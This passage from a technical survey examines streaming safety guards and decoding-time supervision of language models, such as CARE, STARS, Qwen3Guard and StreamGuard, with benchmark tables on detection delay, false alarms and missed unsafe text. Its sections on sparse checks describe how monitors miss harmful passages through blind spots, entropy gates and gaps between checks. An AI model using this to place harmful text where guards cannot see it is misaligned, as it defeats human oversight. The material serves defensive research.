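Uneven lengths are a more serious problem, as the CARDS results show. To process several responses together, Li and colleagues ended all their segments at once, based on the average entropy across the batch, a compromise that fixed lengths avoid. With Mistral-7B, the average reward fell from 12.17 for single responses to 10.78 in batches of two and 9.74 in batches of four. The unsupervised model scored 5.05, so batches of four lost about a third of the gain. GPT-4's ratings fell less, from 7.66 to 7.48.

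A fixed segment boundary can fall in the middle of a sentence. A segment that stops after "The quickest way to get into a locked car is" is hard for the supervisor to judge, since the next words could be "to call a locksmith". Li and colleagues found that reward scores were more accurate on their entropy-based segments than on fixed ones. Quamar and colleagues say they avoid the problem by using reward models suited to unfinished text, but they describe the 0.3-billion-parameter reward model in their harmlessness tests as general-purpose.

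The STARS evaluation covered six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A judge compared each response with one from ordinary decoding, considering only harmlessness, and had to choose a winner, so a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. Best-of-n generated about ten responses to match STARS's computation.

| Win rate against ordinary decoding | HH-RLHF, STARS | HH-RLHF, best of 10 | HarmfulQA, STARS | HarmfulQA, best of 10 |
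|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.5% | 74.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.5% | 70.1% | 75.9% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.0% | 66.3% | 70.7% | 72.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 66.7% | 65.9% | 66.4% | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 62.5% | 63.6% | 53.2% | 51.1% |

Averaged over the six models, STARS and best-of-n differ by less than half a point on each dataset. Checking segments gave no measurable advantage over choosing among ten complete responses with the same computation. However, STARS can show accepted text earlier, while best-of-n has to finish all ten responses before it shows anything. The conference version describes STARS's alignment quality as competitive with dynamic methods and claims higher throughput.

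### CARE goes back and rewrites

CARDS and STARS reject text at the point of acceptance and can't return to a segment once they have accepted it. A rollback system can, as long as the reader has not yet seen the text. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, use a buffer for this, a store of the most recent tokens that the program has not yet released. (This is a different group from the one that developed SIA.)

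With a 40-token buffer, CARE works as follows.

1. The base model writes, and the program keeps the latest 40 tokens hidden.
2. After every 20 new tokens, a guard model reads the request and the entire response so far and labels the response safe or unsafe. Each token gets two checks before its release.
3. If the label is unsafe, the program rolls back the 40 hidden tokens.
4. The base model receives its own deleted answer with an instruction to criticise it, beginning "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". The program puts the criticism in the buffer, and the response continues from there.
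5. The guard checks the new text. If it is still unsafe, the program tries again, up to a limit.

The check rate is only 5%, but the guard rereads the whole text at each check, so a later check can catch something that an earlier one missed. Its single verdict doesn't identify which token caused the problem, so the program has to delete the entire buffer.

The tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on BeaverTails prompts, with up to five attempts. Quality is the percentage of comparisons won against GPT-4o. The tests applied contrastive decoding, which steers the model away from the predictions of an uncensored version of itself, either on every token or only after a rollback.

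| Method | Harmful responses | Quality | Average wait in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding on every token | 6.55% | 0.01 | not applicable |
| Rollback, then an ordinary new attempt | 10.06% | 58.34 | 66.2 |
| Rollback, then contrastive decoding | 4.57% | 49.63 | 57.7 |
| Rollback, then the opening phrase alone | 6.09% | 55.24 | 54.2 |
| Rollback, then full self-critique | 4.53% | 55.95 | 57.1 |

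Without supervision, 12.28% of responses were harmful. Contrastive decoding on every token ruined the text, but using it only after a rollback preserved most of the quality and left fewer harmful responses. This is strong evidence for intervening only where a guard flags a problem. The self-critique itself contributed less than its fixed opening phrase, which alone achieved over 70% of the reduction in harmful responses compared with an ordinary new attempt, probably because an apology leads naturally to a refusal.

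The safety figures have a serious weakness, because the same guard monitored the responses and counted the harmful ones. Any harmful text it missed would pass the check and then count as safe. An independent judge would probably find that more than 4.53% of responses were harmful.

Many of the remaining failures are probably responses for which CARE ran out of attempts, because it then continues with rejected text, much as MARA does when no candidate passes. Hu, Huang and colleagues suggest refusing at that point as future work.

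### How buffer length affects the wait

CARE makes the reader wait for the buffer to fill and then again for each rewrite:

wait in tokens = b × (1 + number of rewrites)

where b is the buffer length. The average of 57.1 tokens with a 40-token buffer implies 0.43 rewrites per response. At 20 ms per token, a response with no alarm starts to appear after 0.8 seconds, and the average total wait is 1.1 seconds. These figures leave out the guard's own computation, which may be considerable for a model with 13 billion parameters that runs every 20 tokens.

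Hu, Huang and colleagues compared two ways to use more waiting time. When they allowed more attempts with a short buffer, the harmful rate levelled off at around 4.5%. When they allowed one attempt and lengthened the buffer up to 60 tokens, the rate kept falling and reached about 1% at an average wait of 120 tokens. Quality declined gradually in both cases.

A longer buffer probably helps because the program can return to a point before the response went wrong. With a short buffer, the program has already released text that leads toward harm, and each new attempt continues from that text. But an average wait of 120 tokens with a buffer of at most 60 implies an average of at least one rewrite per response, although only about 12% of the original responses were harmful. CARE at this setting may therefore have rewritten many good responses, a possible drawback to weigh against its 1% rate.

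One variant saves computation by stopping the checks after the first alarm and applying the intervention to the rest of the response. With contrastive decoding at full strength, it reduced the average wait from 57.7 to 39.9 tokens and the harmful rate from 4.57% to 3.54%, but quality fell from 49.63 to 45.41. At a slightly lower strength, the harmful rate was 9.57%, compared with 7.32% for the full system. The variant is suitable only if the intervention is reliable enough to use without further checks.

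### Speculative methods built for safety

Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, give the draft model a say in the output. Their method, SSD, uses a small model with extra safety training to draft tokens for a larger one. For each possible token, it mixes the two models' probabilities:

score = P_large + α × (P_small − P_large)

Suppose the large model gives "Sure" 0.70 and "Sorry" 0.05, while the small model gives them 0.02 and 0.80. With α at 0.8, the scores become 0.16 for "Sure" and 0.65 for "Sorry".

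Constant mixing at this strength would make ordinary answers worse, because the small model is less capable. SSD therefore measures the match ratio, the share of recent tokens that the small model drafted and the mixed distribution accepted. In one test with Llama2-13b and a 1.1-billion-parameter draft model, the ratio was clearly lower for harmful requests than for maths problems, especially near the beginning. When the ratio is high, SSD chooses mainly among tokens that both models rank highly. When it is low, SSD also admits tokens that only the small model ranks highly, such as the start of a refusal. Measuring this disagreement needs no extra model calls, because speculative decoding already compares the two models.

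Wang and colleagues report that SSD generates text faster than the large model alone and, for the weakly aligned Vicuna, improves safety more than fine-tuning the model directly. However, the small model's influence reduced accuracy in the NGSD tests described earlier, where SSD's scores on school maths problems fell much more than NGSD's.

*SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a separate safety check to the verification pass. The draft model writes a segment, usually one step of reasoning, and the target model reads it and rates its quality from 0 to 9. A small classifier then uses the target's internal state at the end of the segment to estimate whether the text is safe. The target has to read the segment anyway, so the safety score takes almost no extra time. SafeSpec does not preserve the target's distribution, because acceptance depends on a quality rating and not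 on p and q.

After an unsafe score, SafeSpec rolls back one segment, inserts a reminder to check for harm and draws K new segments from the draft model. It keeps the one with the highest safety score. If each draw has a probability p of passing, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If the classifier approves each draw with probability p = 0.1, it approves at least one of eight draws 57% of the time. If the rollback and the reminder raise p to 0.3, that figure rises to 94%, so a better starting point can save many attempts. But choosing the best of many segments favours those that the classifier wrongly rates as safe.

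With Qwen3-32B as the target and Qwen3-1.7B as the draft, Xu and colleagues report a 15% reduction in attack success and a 2.06-fold speedup on harmless requests. The speedup does not apply under attack, when the program has to delete segments and sample replacements. A service that expects many attacks should measure speed under attack separately.

### Choosing between tokens, blocks and segments

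A value model that compares ten candidate tokens at each position has to check every token, because each candidate leads to a different text and a pass over one drafted block covers only one of them. Checking every token also suits a small classifier that reads the base model's own states, because checking in blocks would save little time and every late rejection would waste base-model steps.

Checking in blocks works best when a separate guard labels each token and rarely rejects one. The operator can measure the rejection rate on ordinary traffic, use the square-root formula to choose an initial block length, and then shorten the block if readers notice the pauses. If the rejection rate is several times higher on harmful requests, responses to them will be slow, which may be acceptable for a service that receives few such requests.

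Checking whole segments makes sense when the supervisor can judge only complete thoughts, as with reward models trained on finished responses. Ending those segments at sentence or step boundaries is safer than ending them at arbitrary points, unless large batches require a fixed length. With an ordinary guard, scoring every token is better because the program can then keep the good text before a rejection instead of deleting the whole segment.

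Token-level and segment-level checks can also be combined. *Token-Guard* (Zhu, Rong and Luo, 2026) filters candidate tokens for signs of factual error and scores the resulting segments. If a segment is doubtful, it rewrites only a three-token window around the weakest word. With Llama-3.1-8B, average F1 over seven question-answering datasets rose from 28.3 to 51.0. Such small repairs suit a wrong date better than a dangerous answer, because the danger usually extends to the surrounding sentences.

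When a service streams text, the size of its buffer matters as much as the unit of checking. The buffer has to cover the interval between checks plus the amount of harmful text the guard needs to detect a problem. If checks come every 20 tokens and the guard typically needs 30 tokens of harmful text, a 40-token buffer will sometimes release the beginning of that text, while a 50-token buffer would usually hold it back.

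## Detecting where a response turns unsafe

The right buffer length depends partly on the detection delay, which is the number of tokens a base model generates after the text becomes unsafe and before the guard flags it. To measure this delay, researchers first have to decide where the text becomes unsafe, a point called the onset.

### Why the onset is hard to locate

Few tokens are unsafe by themselves. "Mix", "the" and "powder" appear in cake recipes as well as in instructions for explosives, and only the combination of words makes a passage dangerous. The Qwen Team reports that human annotators seldom agree on the exact token where a response turns unsafe. It therefore asked them to mark the earliest unsafe sentence, but still had to discard samples on which they disagreed.

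A text can also be harmless so far but almost certain to become harmful. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "To build a bomb, first you must". This fragment contains no dangerous information, but most ways of finishing the sentence would add some.

Developers can therefore train a supervisor to answer either of two questions:

- **Is this text already unsafe?** The supervisor judges only what the base model has written so far.
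- **Will this text end unsafe?** The supervisor forecasts the finished response, as a value function does.

If a judge applies the same standard throughout, a response that is already unsafe will also end unsafe, because the finished text still contains the unsafe passage. A response can also be safe so far and still end unsafe, so a perfect forecaster would raise its alarm at the onset or earlier. It would also stop some responses that would have ended safely, including one in five of those with an 80% forecast of ending unsafe.

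### How the Qwen Team labels the onset

Qwen3Guard has a generative version, which reads whole responses, and a streaming version, which labels each token. The streaming version learns whether the text is already unsafe, so its training data needs an onset for every unsafe response. The Qwen Team finds it automatically:

1. For each token in the response, several language models continue the text from that point.
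2. The generative version judges each finished response. The text so far passes this test if at least 85% of the continuations lead to an unsafe or controversial response. In pilot experiments, this threshold agreed well with human labels.
3. A large language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, judges the text so far, with instructions not to predict what comes next.
4. The first token at which both tests indicate a problem becomes the onset. That token and all later ones receive the label of the whole response, and earlier tokens count as safe.

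Suppose a book-club assistant's response counts as "unsafe" if it reveals the culprit in a detective novel. The shares below are invented.

| Text so far | Continuations that reveal the culprit | Has the text revealed the culprit? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story is set in a hotel. | 30% | No | Safe |
| … In the last chapter, | 70% | No | Safe |
| … we learn that | 90% | No | Safe |
| … the thief is the | 98% | No | Safe |
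| … cook, | 100% | Yes | Unsafe |
| … who makes excellent soup. | 100% | Yes | Unsafe |

If the share first passes 85% at "that", the continuations alone would put the onset five words before "cook". The language model in step 3 corrects this. The Qwen Team added it because some models write harmful continuations even from a harmless opening. The continuations can in turn correct the language model, which might label "You should kill" unsafe even in an answer about a frozen computer, where nearly every continuation would be "the process".

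The remark about soup is harmless but still gets the unsafe label, because each label describes the whole text up to that token.

Kavumba and colleagues trained their guard, StreamGuard, to forecast instead. In the example, its targets would be the shares themselves (0.30, 0.70, 0.90 and so on). Four language models each wrote four continuations from every selected point, and the generative version of Qwen3Guard scored the 16 finished responses. The target was the average score.

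The usual method gives every opening the label of the finished response, so it marks words such as "The" as unsafe whenever an unsafe response begins with them. It has been criticized for this, but the labels are still right on average, as they are for a value function. The main benefit of using 16 continuations is therefore probably a less noisy target.

Both procedures require a lot of computation. Sampling sixteen continuations from every token of a 200-token response would produce 3,200 continuations. Labelling only the first token and every eighth token after it would require about 400, and a version of StreamGuard trained this way performed about as well as the main version.

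### Accuracy of streaming and whole-response guards

The streaming version of Qwen3Guard is slightly less accurate than the generative version, which processes the whole response before classifying it. The table gives the Qwen Team's average F1 scores for the 8-billion-parameter models.

| Responses | Generative version | Streaming version |
|---|---|---|
| English | 83.9 | 81.1 |
| Chinese | 87.1 | 85.0 |
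| Multilingual | 77.6 | 75.8 |

For each benchmark or language, the averages use the better score from two settings, one that treats controversial text as unsafe and one that treats it as safe. An operator who must choose one setting in advance would probably get somewhat lower scores.

*PGuard* tested both versions at the stricter setting on eight sets of responses and found a larger gap, with the whole-response version scoring 0.866 and the streaming version 0.830. The streaming version did better on two of the eight sets but trailed by 15 points on S-Eval. PGuard's own recurrent version reached 0.860 while scoring only every tenth token, so a streaming guard can come close to a whole-response guard. Its developers labelled segments of text and trained the guard on positions near the end of each segment, which meant they did not need to identify exactly where a response turned unsafe.

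F1 does not measure when a guard flags a response. A streaming guard that flagged unsafe responses only at the last token could have an excellent F1 score and still be useless for stopping them.

### How soon the alarm comes

The Qwen Team measured timing by comparing the streaming version's first flag with the sentence that human annotators had marked. The flag fell within that sentence in about 86% of 813 unsafe responses. In 66.8% of 569 samples that also included the model's reasoning, the guard detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens. The team attributes the weaker result to the informal, unstructured style of reasoning text.

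Kavumba and colleagues repeated the test on the 813 responses, counting an alarm as on time if it came by the end of the marked sentence. The last column shows how often each guard flagged safe responses from XSTest, which use wording similar to unsafe requests.

| Guard (8 billion parameters) | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, streaming, strict setting | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
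| StreamGuard, average of continuations | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, most harmful continuation | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| StreamGuard, least harmful continuation | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

StreamGuard's main version missed fewer unsafe responses, but its alarms were not measurably earlier. Each guard was on time for about 97.5% of the responses it caught. The test can't detect an improvement of a few tokens within a sentence. The guards also differ in base model and training data, so the training target may not explain all of the difference.

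Basing the training target on the most harmful continuation produces earlier alarms but also more false ones. Results also depend on which models write the continuations. Training on continuations from Llama 3 8B alone gave an on-time rate of 93.8%, compared with 85.9% for Qwen2.5 7B alone. An operator's base model may continue a text differently from either, which would make the forecast less accurate.

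A more serious limitation is that the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of these responses. A program that stopped every response at its second token would be on time in almost 100% of cases, with no penalty for false alarms because the test contains no safe responses. Only about 73 of the 813 responses turn unsafe later, so the results provide little evidence about whether a guard can detect a change partway through.

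*NExT-Guard* used a finer measure, with human annotators marking the first explicitly unsafe token in 300 responses chosen because their unsafe passages were easy to locate. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard tended to raise its alarm before that token, which the paper attributes to overreacting to keywords. But all of these responses did become unsafe, so an early alarm could also be a correct prediction. Testing the same guard on safe responses with similar openings would help distinguish the two explanations.

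### The Streaming Content Monitor

*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the developers of CARDS) used a simpler labelling method for its Streaming Content Monitor (SCM). Its dataset, FineHarm, contains about 29,000 prompts with responses. A language model marked the harmful sentences, and a program then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful and all other words as benign.

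The labels are therefore only a rough guide to where a response turns unsafe. In a sentence such as "Here are the steps for breaking into the account", the word "steps" would be labelled harmful. The researchers chose this method after trying two others. One compared the word probabilities of an aligned and an uncensored model, and the other asked a language model to delete the harmful words. SCM scored 97.91 with the chosen labels, and 89.92 and 92.76 with the others.

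SCM learns to label each token and to classify the whole response. Training adds a penalty when it classifies a response as harmful without flagging any of its tokens. The table compares SCM with ordinary classifiers trained on complete responses. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and benign responses.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary classifier, complete response | Ordinary classifier, after every token | SCM, after every token |
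|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 95.74 | 88.77 | 95.64 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.19 | 87.79 | 97.91 |
| 7 billion | 92.75 | 78.60 | 97.45 |

The ordinary classifiers did much worse on unfinished text, mainly because of false alarms. About a third of the 7-billion-parameter classifier's alarms were false, even though an alarm required ten flagged tokens scoring at least 0.9. SCM almost matched whole-response detection at the two smaller sizes. Its lead at 7 billion parameters is less convincing because the ordinary classifier of that size did unusually badly even on complete responses.

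The test responses came from the same dataset as the training responses. On the eight sets used by *PGuard*, the 7-billion-parameter SCM had an average F1 of 0.782, with 0.973 on FineHarm and 0.590 on XSTest. An operator should therefore not expect the FineHarm accuracy on other kinds of text.

On average, SCM flagged a harmful response after processing 18% of it. It flagged about half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of tokens and over 80% within the first 30%.

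### Why the share of a response read can mislead

The 18% figure is measured from the start of the response, not from where the harm begins, so it isn't a detection delay. An alarm at 18% is fast if the harm begins at 17%. If the harm begins in the first sentence, the reader may already have seen about 75 words, based on the average harmful response in FineHarm of about 416 words.

The share also depends on the length of the full response. Yu and colleagues report that their sentence-level guard, SentGuard, read 26.7% of the text in unsafe responses on BeaverTails before raising an alarm, but only 4.7% on WildGuardTest. Given the number of tokens saved by stopping early, that works out to about 23 tokens on BeaverTails and 22 on WildGuardTest. The percentages differ because the WildGuardTest responses were about five times as long.

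*PGuard* reports that 86.3% of the unsafe responses it detected triggered an alarm within the first 10% of tokens. This figure has the same problem, and it also excludes the unsafe responses PGuard missed.

Yu and colleagues also compared guards by the share of unsafe responses they flagged within two sentences. The table shows their results on WildGuardTest.

| Guard | Flagged within two sentences | Safe responses wrongly flagged |
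|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, generative version | 71.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, streaming version | 52.8% | 4.0% |
| SentGuard | 88.7% | 4.5% |

On all five benchmarks in the study, the generative version flagged more unsafe responses within two sentences than the streaming version, but it also flagged more safe ones, so it may be faster partly because it flags text more readily. SentGuard's result on WildGuardTest is better evidence of an improvement, because it was much faster than the streaming version with nearly the same false-alarm rate. Across the five benchmarks, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences and 7.41% of safe responses at some point.

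SentGuard's training included unfinished responses, with extra examples from around the first unsafe sentence. Without them, the share of responses flagged within two sentences on WildGuardTest fell to 61.3%. Yu and colleagues conclude that sentences are a better unit than tokens because single tokens carry too little meaning. Their results support training on unfinished text more directly than checking only at sentence ends, because the token-level guard differed both in how it was trained and in when it checked.

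### Waiting for more than one unsafe score

A guard can briefly give a harmless word a high score, so the program can wait for further evidence before stopping the response. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard raises an alarm only when it flags two consecutive tokens, a rule the Qwen Team calls debouncing. Kavumba and colleagues used the same rule in their timing tests.

SCM instead counts all the flagged tokens in the response so far, adjacent or not, and stops when the total reaches k. As Li and colleagues raised k from 1 towards 10, precision (the share of alarms that were correct) rose from about 0.84 to 0.98, while recall (the share of harmful responses caught) fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. They used k = 4 for their main results.

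To illustrate the tradeoff between false alarms and detection delay, suppose a guard flags 1% of safe tokens and either 90% or 50% of tokens after a response turns unsafe, with independent errors.

| Alarm rule | False alarm in 500 safe tokens | Average delay at 90% | Average delay at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 99.3% | 1.1 tokens | 2 tokens |
| Two in a row | 4.8% | 2.3 tokens | 6 tokens |
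| Three in a row | 0.05% | 3.7 tokens | 14 tokens |
| Four in total | 74% | 4.4 tokens | 8 tokens |

With a reliable guard, requiring two flags in a row prevents most false alarms and adds about one token of delay. With a guard that flags only half of the unsafe tokens, the same rule triples the delay and can miss short passages. In an unsafe passage of five tokens, this guard would flag at least one token 97% of the time but two in a row only 59%. The delays include the onset token and assume no earlier flags.

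Counting flags over the whole response protects less against false alarms as responses get longer, because isolated errors add up. A count of consecutive flags resets at every token the guard labels safe, so isolated errors don't add up. But errors on neighbouring tokens are correlated, so requiring two flags in a row prevents fewer false alarms than the table indicates.

The rule also has to match the training labels. Qwen3Guard's labels stay unsafe after the onset, so a well-trained guard should produce long runs of flags. FineHarm labels words such as "the" and "of" benign even in harmful sentences. About 46% of the sentences in harmful responses are harmful, but only 33% of the words are, so even a perfect monitor would flag only about 70% of the words in a harmful sentence. A rule that requires several flags in a row would often fail on such labels, while one that requires four flags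 in total would take about six words to trigger.

A new alarm rule needs its own calibrated threshold, just as a new checking schedule does. A rule that requires more flags before raising an alarm can use a lower threshold and keep the same false-alarm rate.

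## When sparse checks miss unsafe text

The guards in the timing tests above scored every token or every sentence. A program that skips checks can also miss unsafe text that the supervisor would have flagged, and the right fix depends on how the program misses it.

### Three kinds of miss

Suppose a 60-token response contains a harmful passage at tokens 31 to 35 and is otherwise harmless. The program shows each token to the reader immediately, and the supervisor flags the passage whenever a check covers all of it.

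- **Late detection.** The supervisor checks tokens 20, 40 and 60 and reads the whole response each time. It raises the alarm at token 40, after the reader has seen the passage.
- **A blind spot.** The supervisor follows the same schedule but reads only the last five tokens at each check. At token 40 it reads tokens 36 to 40, so it never raises an alarm.
- **A closed gate.** The supervisor runs only where the base model's entropy is high. The base model is almost certain of each word in the passage, so the gate stays closed and the supervisor doesn't run there.

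| Failure | Does reading the full text help? | Does rollback help? |
|---|---|---|
| Late detection | The supervisor already does this | Yes, if a buffer still hides the passage |
| Blind spot | Yes, but the alarm is still late | Only once something raises an alarm |
| Closed gate | Yes, but only if the gate opens again later | Only once something raises an alarm |

Fixing both blind spots and closed gates therefore requires both repairs. An entropy gate also needs a maximum gap between checks, such as 20 tokens, so that the supervisor runs even when the base model is confident. The program should run one more check when the response ends, since a 20-token limit could otherwise leave up to 19 tokens unchecked.

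Reading the full text helps only if the guard's score stays high after the unsafe passage ends. The Qwen Team's labels stay unsafe after the onset, so a guard trained on them should still flag the response at a later check. A guard trained on Li and colleagues' word-by-word labels might give a low score at token 40 even though it had read token 31.

A monitor that looks for fixed combinations of terms can also detect a combination and still fail, if it releases the chunk that completes that combination (*Withholding the Completing Chunk*, 2026).

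A guard that checks every token can still detect unsafe text late. *ADTGuard* (2026) gives the example of a 236-token response listing suggestions that involve ridicule. The guard stopped the response at token 105, after the reader had received four suggestions, and withheld six.

### How spacing affects the delay

With a check every 20 tokens, the delay is 0 tokens if the unsafe text starts on a checked token and 19 if it starts just after one. If all starting positions are equally likely, the average delay is 9.5 tokens, or 0.19 seconds at 20 ms per token.

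With random checks at the same 5% rate, the average delay between the start of unsafe text and the next check would be 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 tokens, twice as long as with a fixed interval. The delay would also have no upper limit, and it would be at least 60 tokens for 4.6% of onsets. A fixed interval is therefore better than random checks when the operator has no useful signal for choosing positions.

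The checker's own delay adds to this. *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) ran three checkers at every token of the Qwen Team's 813 unsafe responses. When the thresholds allowed false alarms on at most 5% of safe responses, the median delay after unsafe text began was 5 to 7 tokens. With a 1% limit, it was about 8 to 17. A checker that needs 7 tokens of unsafe text would take about 16.5 on average if it ran only every twentieth token, assuming its score stayed high until the next check.

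Sparse checks make alarm rules that require two flags in a row much slower. With checks every 20 tokens, the second flag comes 20 tokens after the first, which raises the average delay from 9.5 to 29.5 tokens. A rule that requires only one flag but uses a higher threshold may suit a sparse schedule better.

Lenin and colleagues designed HaloGuard 2.0 to raise an alarm after one score of at least 0.975 or two consecutive scores of at least 0.70. They required the rule to work on harmful responses of one to three tokens. Rules based on long runs or averages can't catch responses this short, but most benchmarks contain so few of them that missing them hardly changes the overall F1 score.

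A program can prevent late detection by holding each chunk of text in a buffer until the supervisor clears it. Yu and colleagues do this with sentence-like chunks of about 10 tokens. In their simulation, each check took 36 ms, but checking added only 36 ms to the whole response at speeds of 20 to 160 tokens per second, because the supervisor checked one chunk while the base model wrote the next. The reader still has to wait for the first chunk, and a busy server could be slower than the simulation.

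### When a passage falls between checks

When a supervisor has a short window, the spacing of its checks determines whether it finds a harmful passage. In the extreme case, it judges only the token at which it runs. Random checks at a 20% rate then miss a five-token passage with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%. Checking every fifth token uses the same number of checks on average and never misses the passage, because any five consecutive tokens include a checked one.

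Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, cite a general limit for sampled video frames that applies equally to tokens. If a program checks k of N positions, the probability of hitting a passage of length d is at most

k × d / N

At a 20% check rate, evenly spaced checks land in every five-token unsafe passage, but random checks land in only 67% of them. At a 10% rate, even regular spacing misses half of these passages.

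Most supervisors read more than one token at each check, but they may need to see the whole unsafe passage to recognise it. To fit every passage of d tokens inside at least one window of w tokens, checks must be no more than w − d + 1 tokens apart, so the windows must overlap. For a 12-token passage and a 32-token window, the limit is 21 tokens. Checks every 32 tokens would cover every token of the response once, but they would split 34% of such passages between two windows.

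Even a guard that normally processes the whole response can miss part of a long one. HaloGuard 2.0 was trained on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. For longer responses, Lenin and colleagues score one window at the beginning and one at the end, which together cover about twice that length. If this method were applied once to a finished response of 5,000 tokens, at least 900 tokens in the middle would go unchecked.

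### How far safety can fall between checks

A long gap between checks is less risky if the response looked very safe at the last check. The bound below quantifies this using the martingale property that Einbinder and colleagues combine with Ville's inequality to limit unnecessary interventions. The bound is an inference from that property, not one of their theorems.

Of 1,000 responses with a value of 0.95 at the last check, 50 will end unsafe if the base model finishes them alone. Some may fall to a value of 0.5 or lower at a later token. When a response first does so, it has at least a 50% chance of ending unsafe, so at least half of the responses that fall this low will end unsafe. Since only 50 responses end unsafe in total, at most 100 can fall this low, or 10% of the responses.

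In general, if the current value is V, the chance that it ever falls to v or below is at most

(1 − V) / (1 − v)

| Value at the last check | Ever falls to 0.8 | Ever falls to 0.5 | Ever falls to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5% | 2% | 1.3% |
| 0.95 | 25% | 10% | 6.3% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 20% | 12.5% |

The length of the gap does not appear in the formula, so the limit is the same for 20 tokens and for 2,000. The actual chance over a short gap will often be much lower.

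The bound assumes an exact value function. If its estimates have calibration errors like those Einbinder and colleagues' had, a score of 0.95 could correspond to a true value of 0.80. The chance of falling to 0.5 could then be as high as 40%.

It also assumes ordinary sampling from the base model, with the same settings that define the value, so it can fail under greedy decoding. Suppose the value is 0.95 and the most probable next token, with a probability of 0.10, lowers the value to 0.5. Eighteen other tokens have a probability of 0.05 each and always lead to a safe ending. Sampling picks the dangerous token 10% of the time, but greedy decoding picks it every time.

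Even when both assumptions hold, a high value is not a reason to stop checking. A value of 0.95 still means that 5% of these responses will end unsafe without further supervision, or 5,000 a day in a service with 100,000 such responses daily. The bound can support a longer gap before the next check only if the operator can tolerate the remaining failures.

### Why skipped positions remove the safety floor

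A dense value filter can keep every response at or above its threshold only because every token has passed its check. If the filter skips a position, the base model may write a token there that would have failed.

For example, suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the current value is 0.85. One candidate has a probability of 0.8 and raises the value to 0.95, while the other has a probability of 0.2 and lowers it to 0.45. A dense filter always writes the first. If the program skips the check at this position, there is a 20% chance that the value falls to 0.45. The candidates at the next position then have an average value of 0.45 and may all be below 0.7, in which case the filter has to use its fallback even though it is running again.

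If the values are exact, a sparsely filtered response is still, on average, at least as likely to end safely as an unsupervised one. When Einbinder and colleagues' program replaces its first draw, the replacement never has a lower value, and the average value doesn't change at skipped positions. But the operator no longer has a guaranteed minimum for each response, which may matter more than the average in a safety system.

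### Little direct evidence from text

Researchers have published very little on how many unsafe responses get through at different check rates, and the best-known results on sparse steering don't show this either. Hu and colleagues, who developed the entropy-gated method SIA, acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens may have large effects on later text and that high-entropy tokens are not always relevant to safety, but they report only average scores.

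Suppose all 330 responses in a test score 12 under one schedule. Under another, 327 score 12.3 and the other three score −20 because they are dangerous. Both schedules average about 12, so comparing averages would miss the three dangerous responses that the second schedule let through.

The evidence on confident harmful text is indirect. Quamar and colleagues object to uncertainty-based segments, giving the example of a model that confidently invents a citation and elaborates on it for several sentences. In their tests, the entropy-based CARDS discarded an average of 45.2 tokens per rejection, although its average segment was 18.4 tokens long. STARS, which uses fixed segments of 15 tokens, discarded 15.0.

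The long rejected segments fit Quamar and colleagues' explanation, but a longer segment is also more likely to contain a mistake of any kind. They do not report how much of the discarded text was harmful, or how much harmful text either method accepted. CARDS also produced better responses overall, winning or tying 64.5% of comparisons with unsupervised Llama-7B, compared with 60.2% for STARS.

The evidence about checking only the beginning of a response is somewhat better. Yu and colleagues report how many unsafe responses their guard, SentGuard, flagged within a given number of sentences, which is also how many it would catch if the program stopped checking there.

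| Checks stop after | BeaverTails | WildGuardTest | StreamSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sentence | 76.3% | 83.5% | 54.6% |
| 2 sentences | 83.5% | 88.7% | 89.8% |
| 4 sentences | 89.7% | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| 6 sentences | 93.2% | 94.4% | 99.8% |

StreamSafe, the paper's own test set, includes the model's reasoning as well as its answers, which may explain why the first sentence is so much less informative there. On all three sets, the guard continued to find unsafe responses after the second sentence, so checking only the first two sentences would miss some that this guard can detect.

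*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that checks after every sentence interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers and withheld 87.7% of the harmful text. These results used a threshold chosen for early interception, not the paper's stricter limit on false alarms. The Qwen Team came closer to testing a sparse schedule when it simulated running its whole-response guard after every 32 tokens, but it used the simulation to compare running times.

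### Misses that remain with dense checks

A supervisor misses some unsafe text even when it runs at every token, and sparse checks add to those misses. Zibakhsh and colleagues measured the every-token misses for three supervisors: the Qwen Team's smallest streaming guard; SingProbe, a classifier on the base model's internal states; and their own ToRA, which runs a lightly modified copy of the base model's upper layers alongside the original.

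| Checker, run at every token | Unsafe responses missed at a 5% false-alarm limit | Missed at a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, streaming, 0.6 billion parameters | 15.3% | 39.0% |
| ToRA | 16.4% | 40.5% |
| SingProbe | 28.2% | 51.5% |

With a supervisor like these, an operator might gain more by improving the supervisor than by checking more often. Larger guards can do better, but a guard with a good average score can still be weak in one category. HaloGuard 2.0 had the highest average F1 in its developers' comparison but missed 30.1% of the unsafe responses in WildGuardTest.

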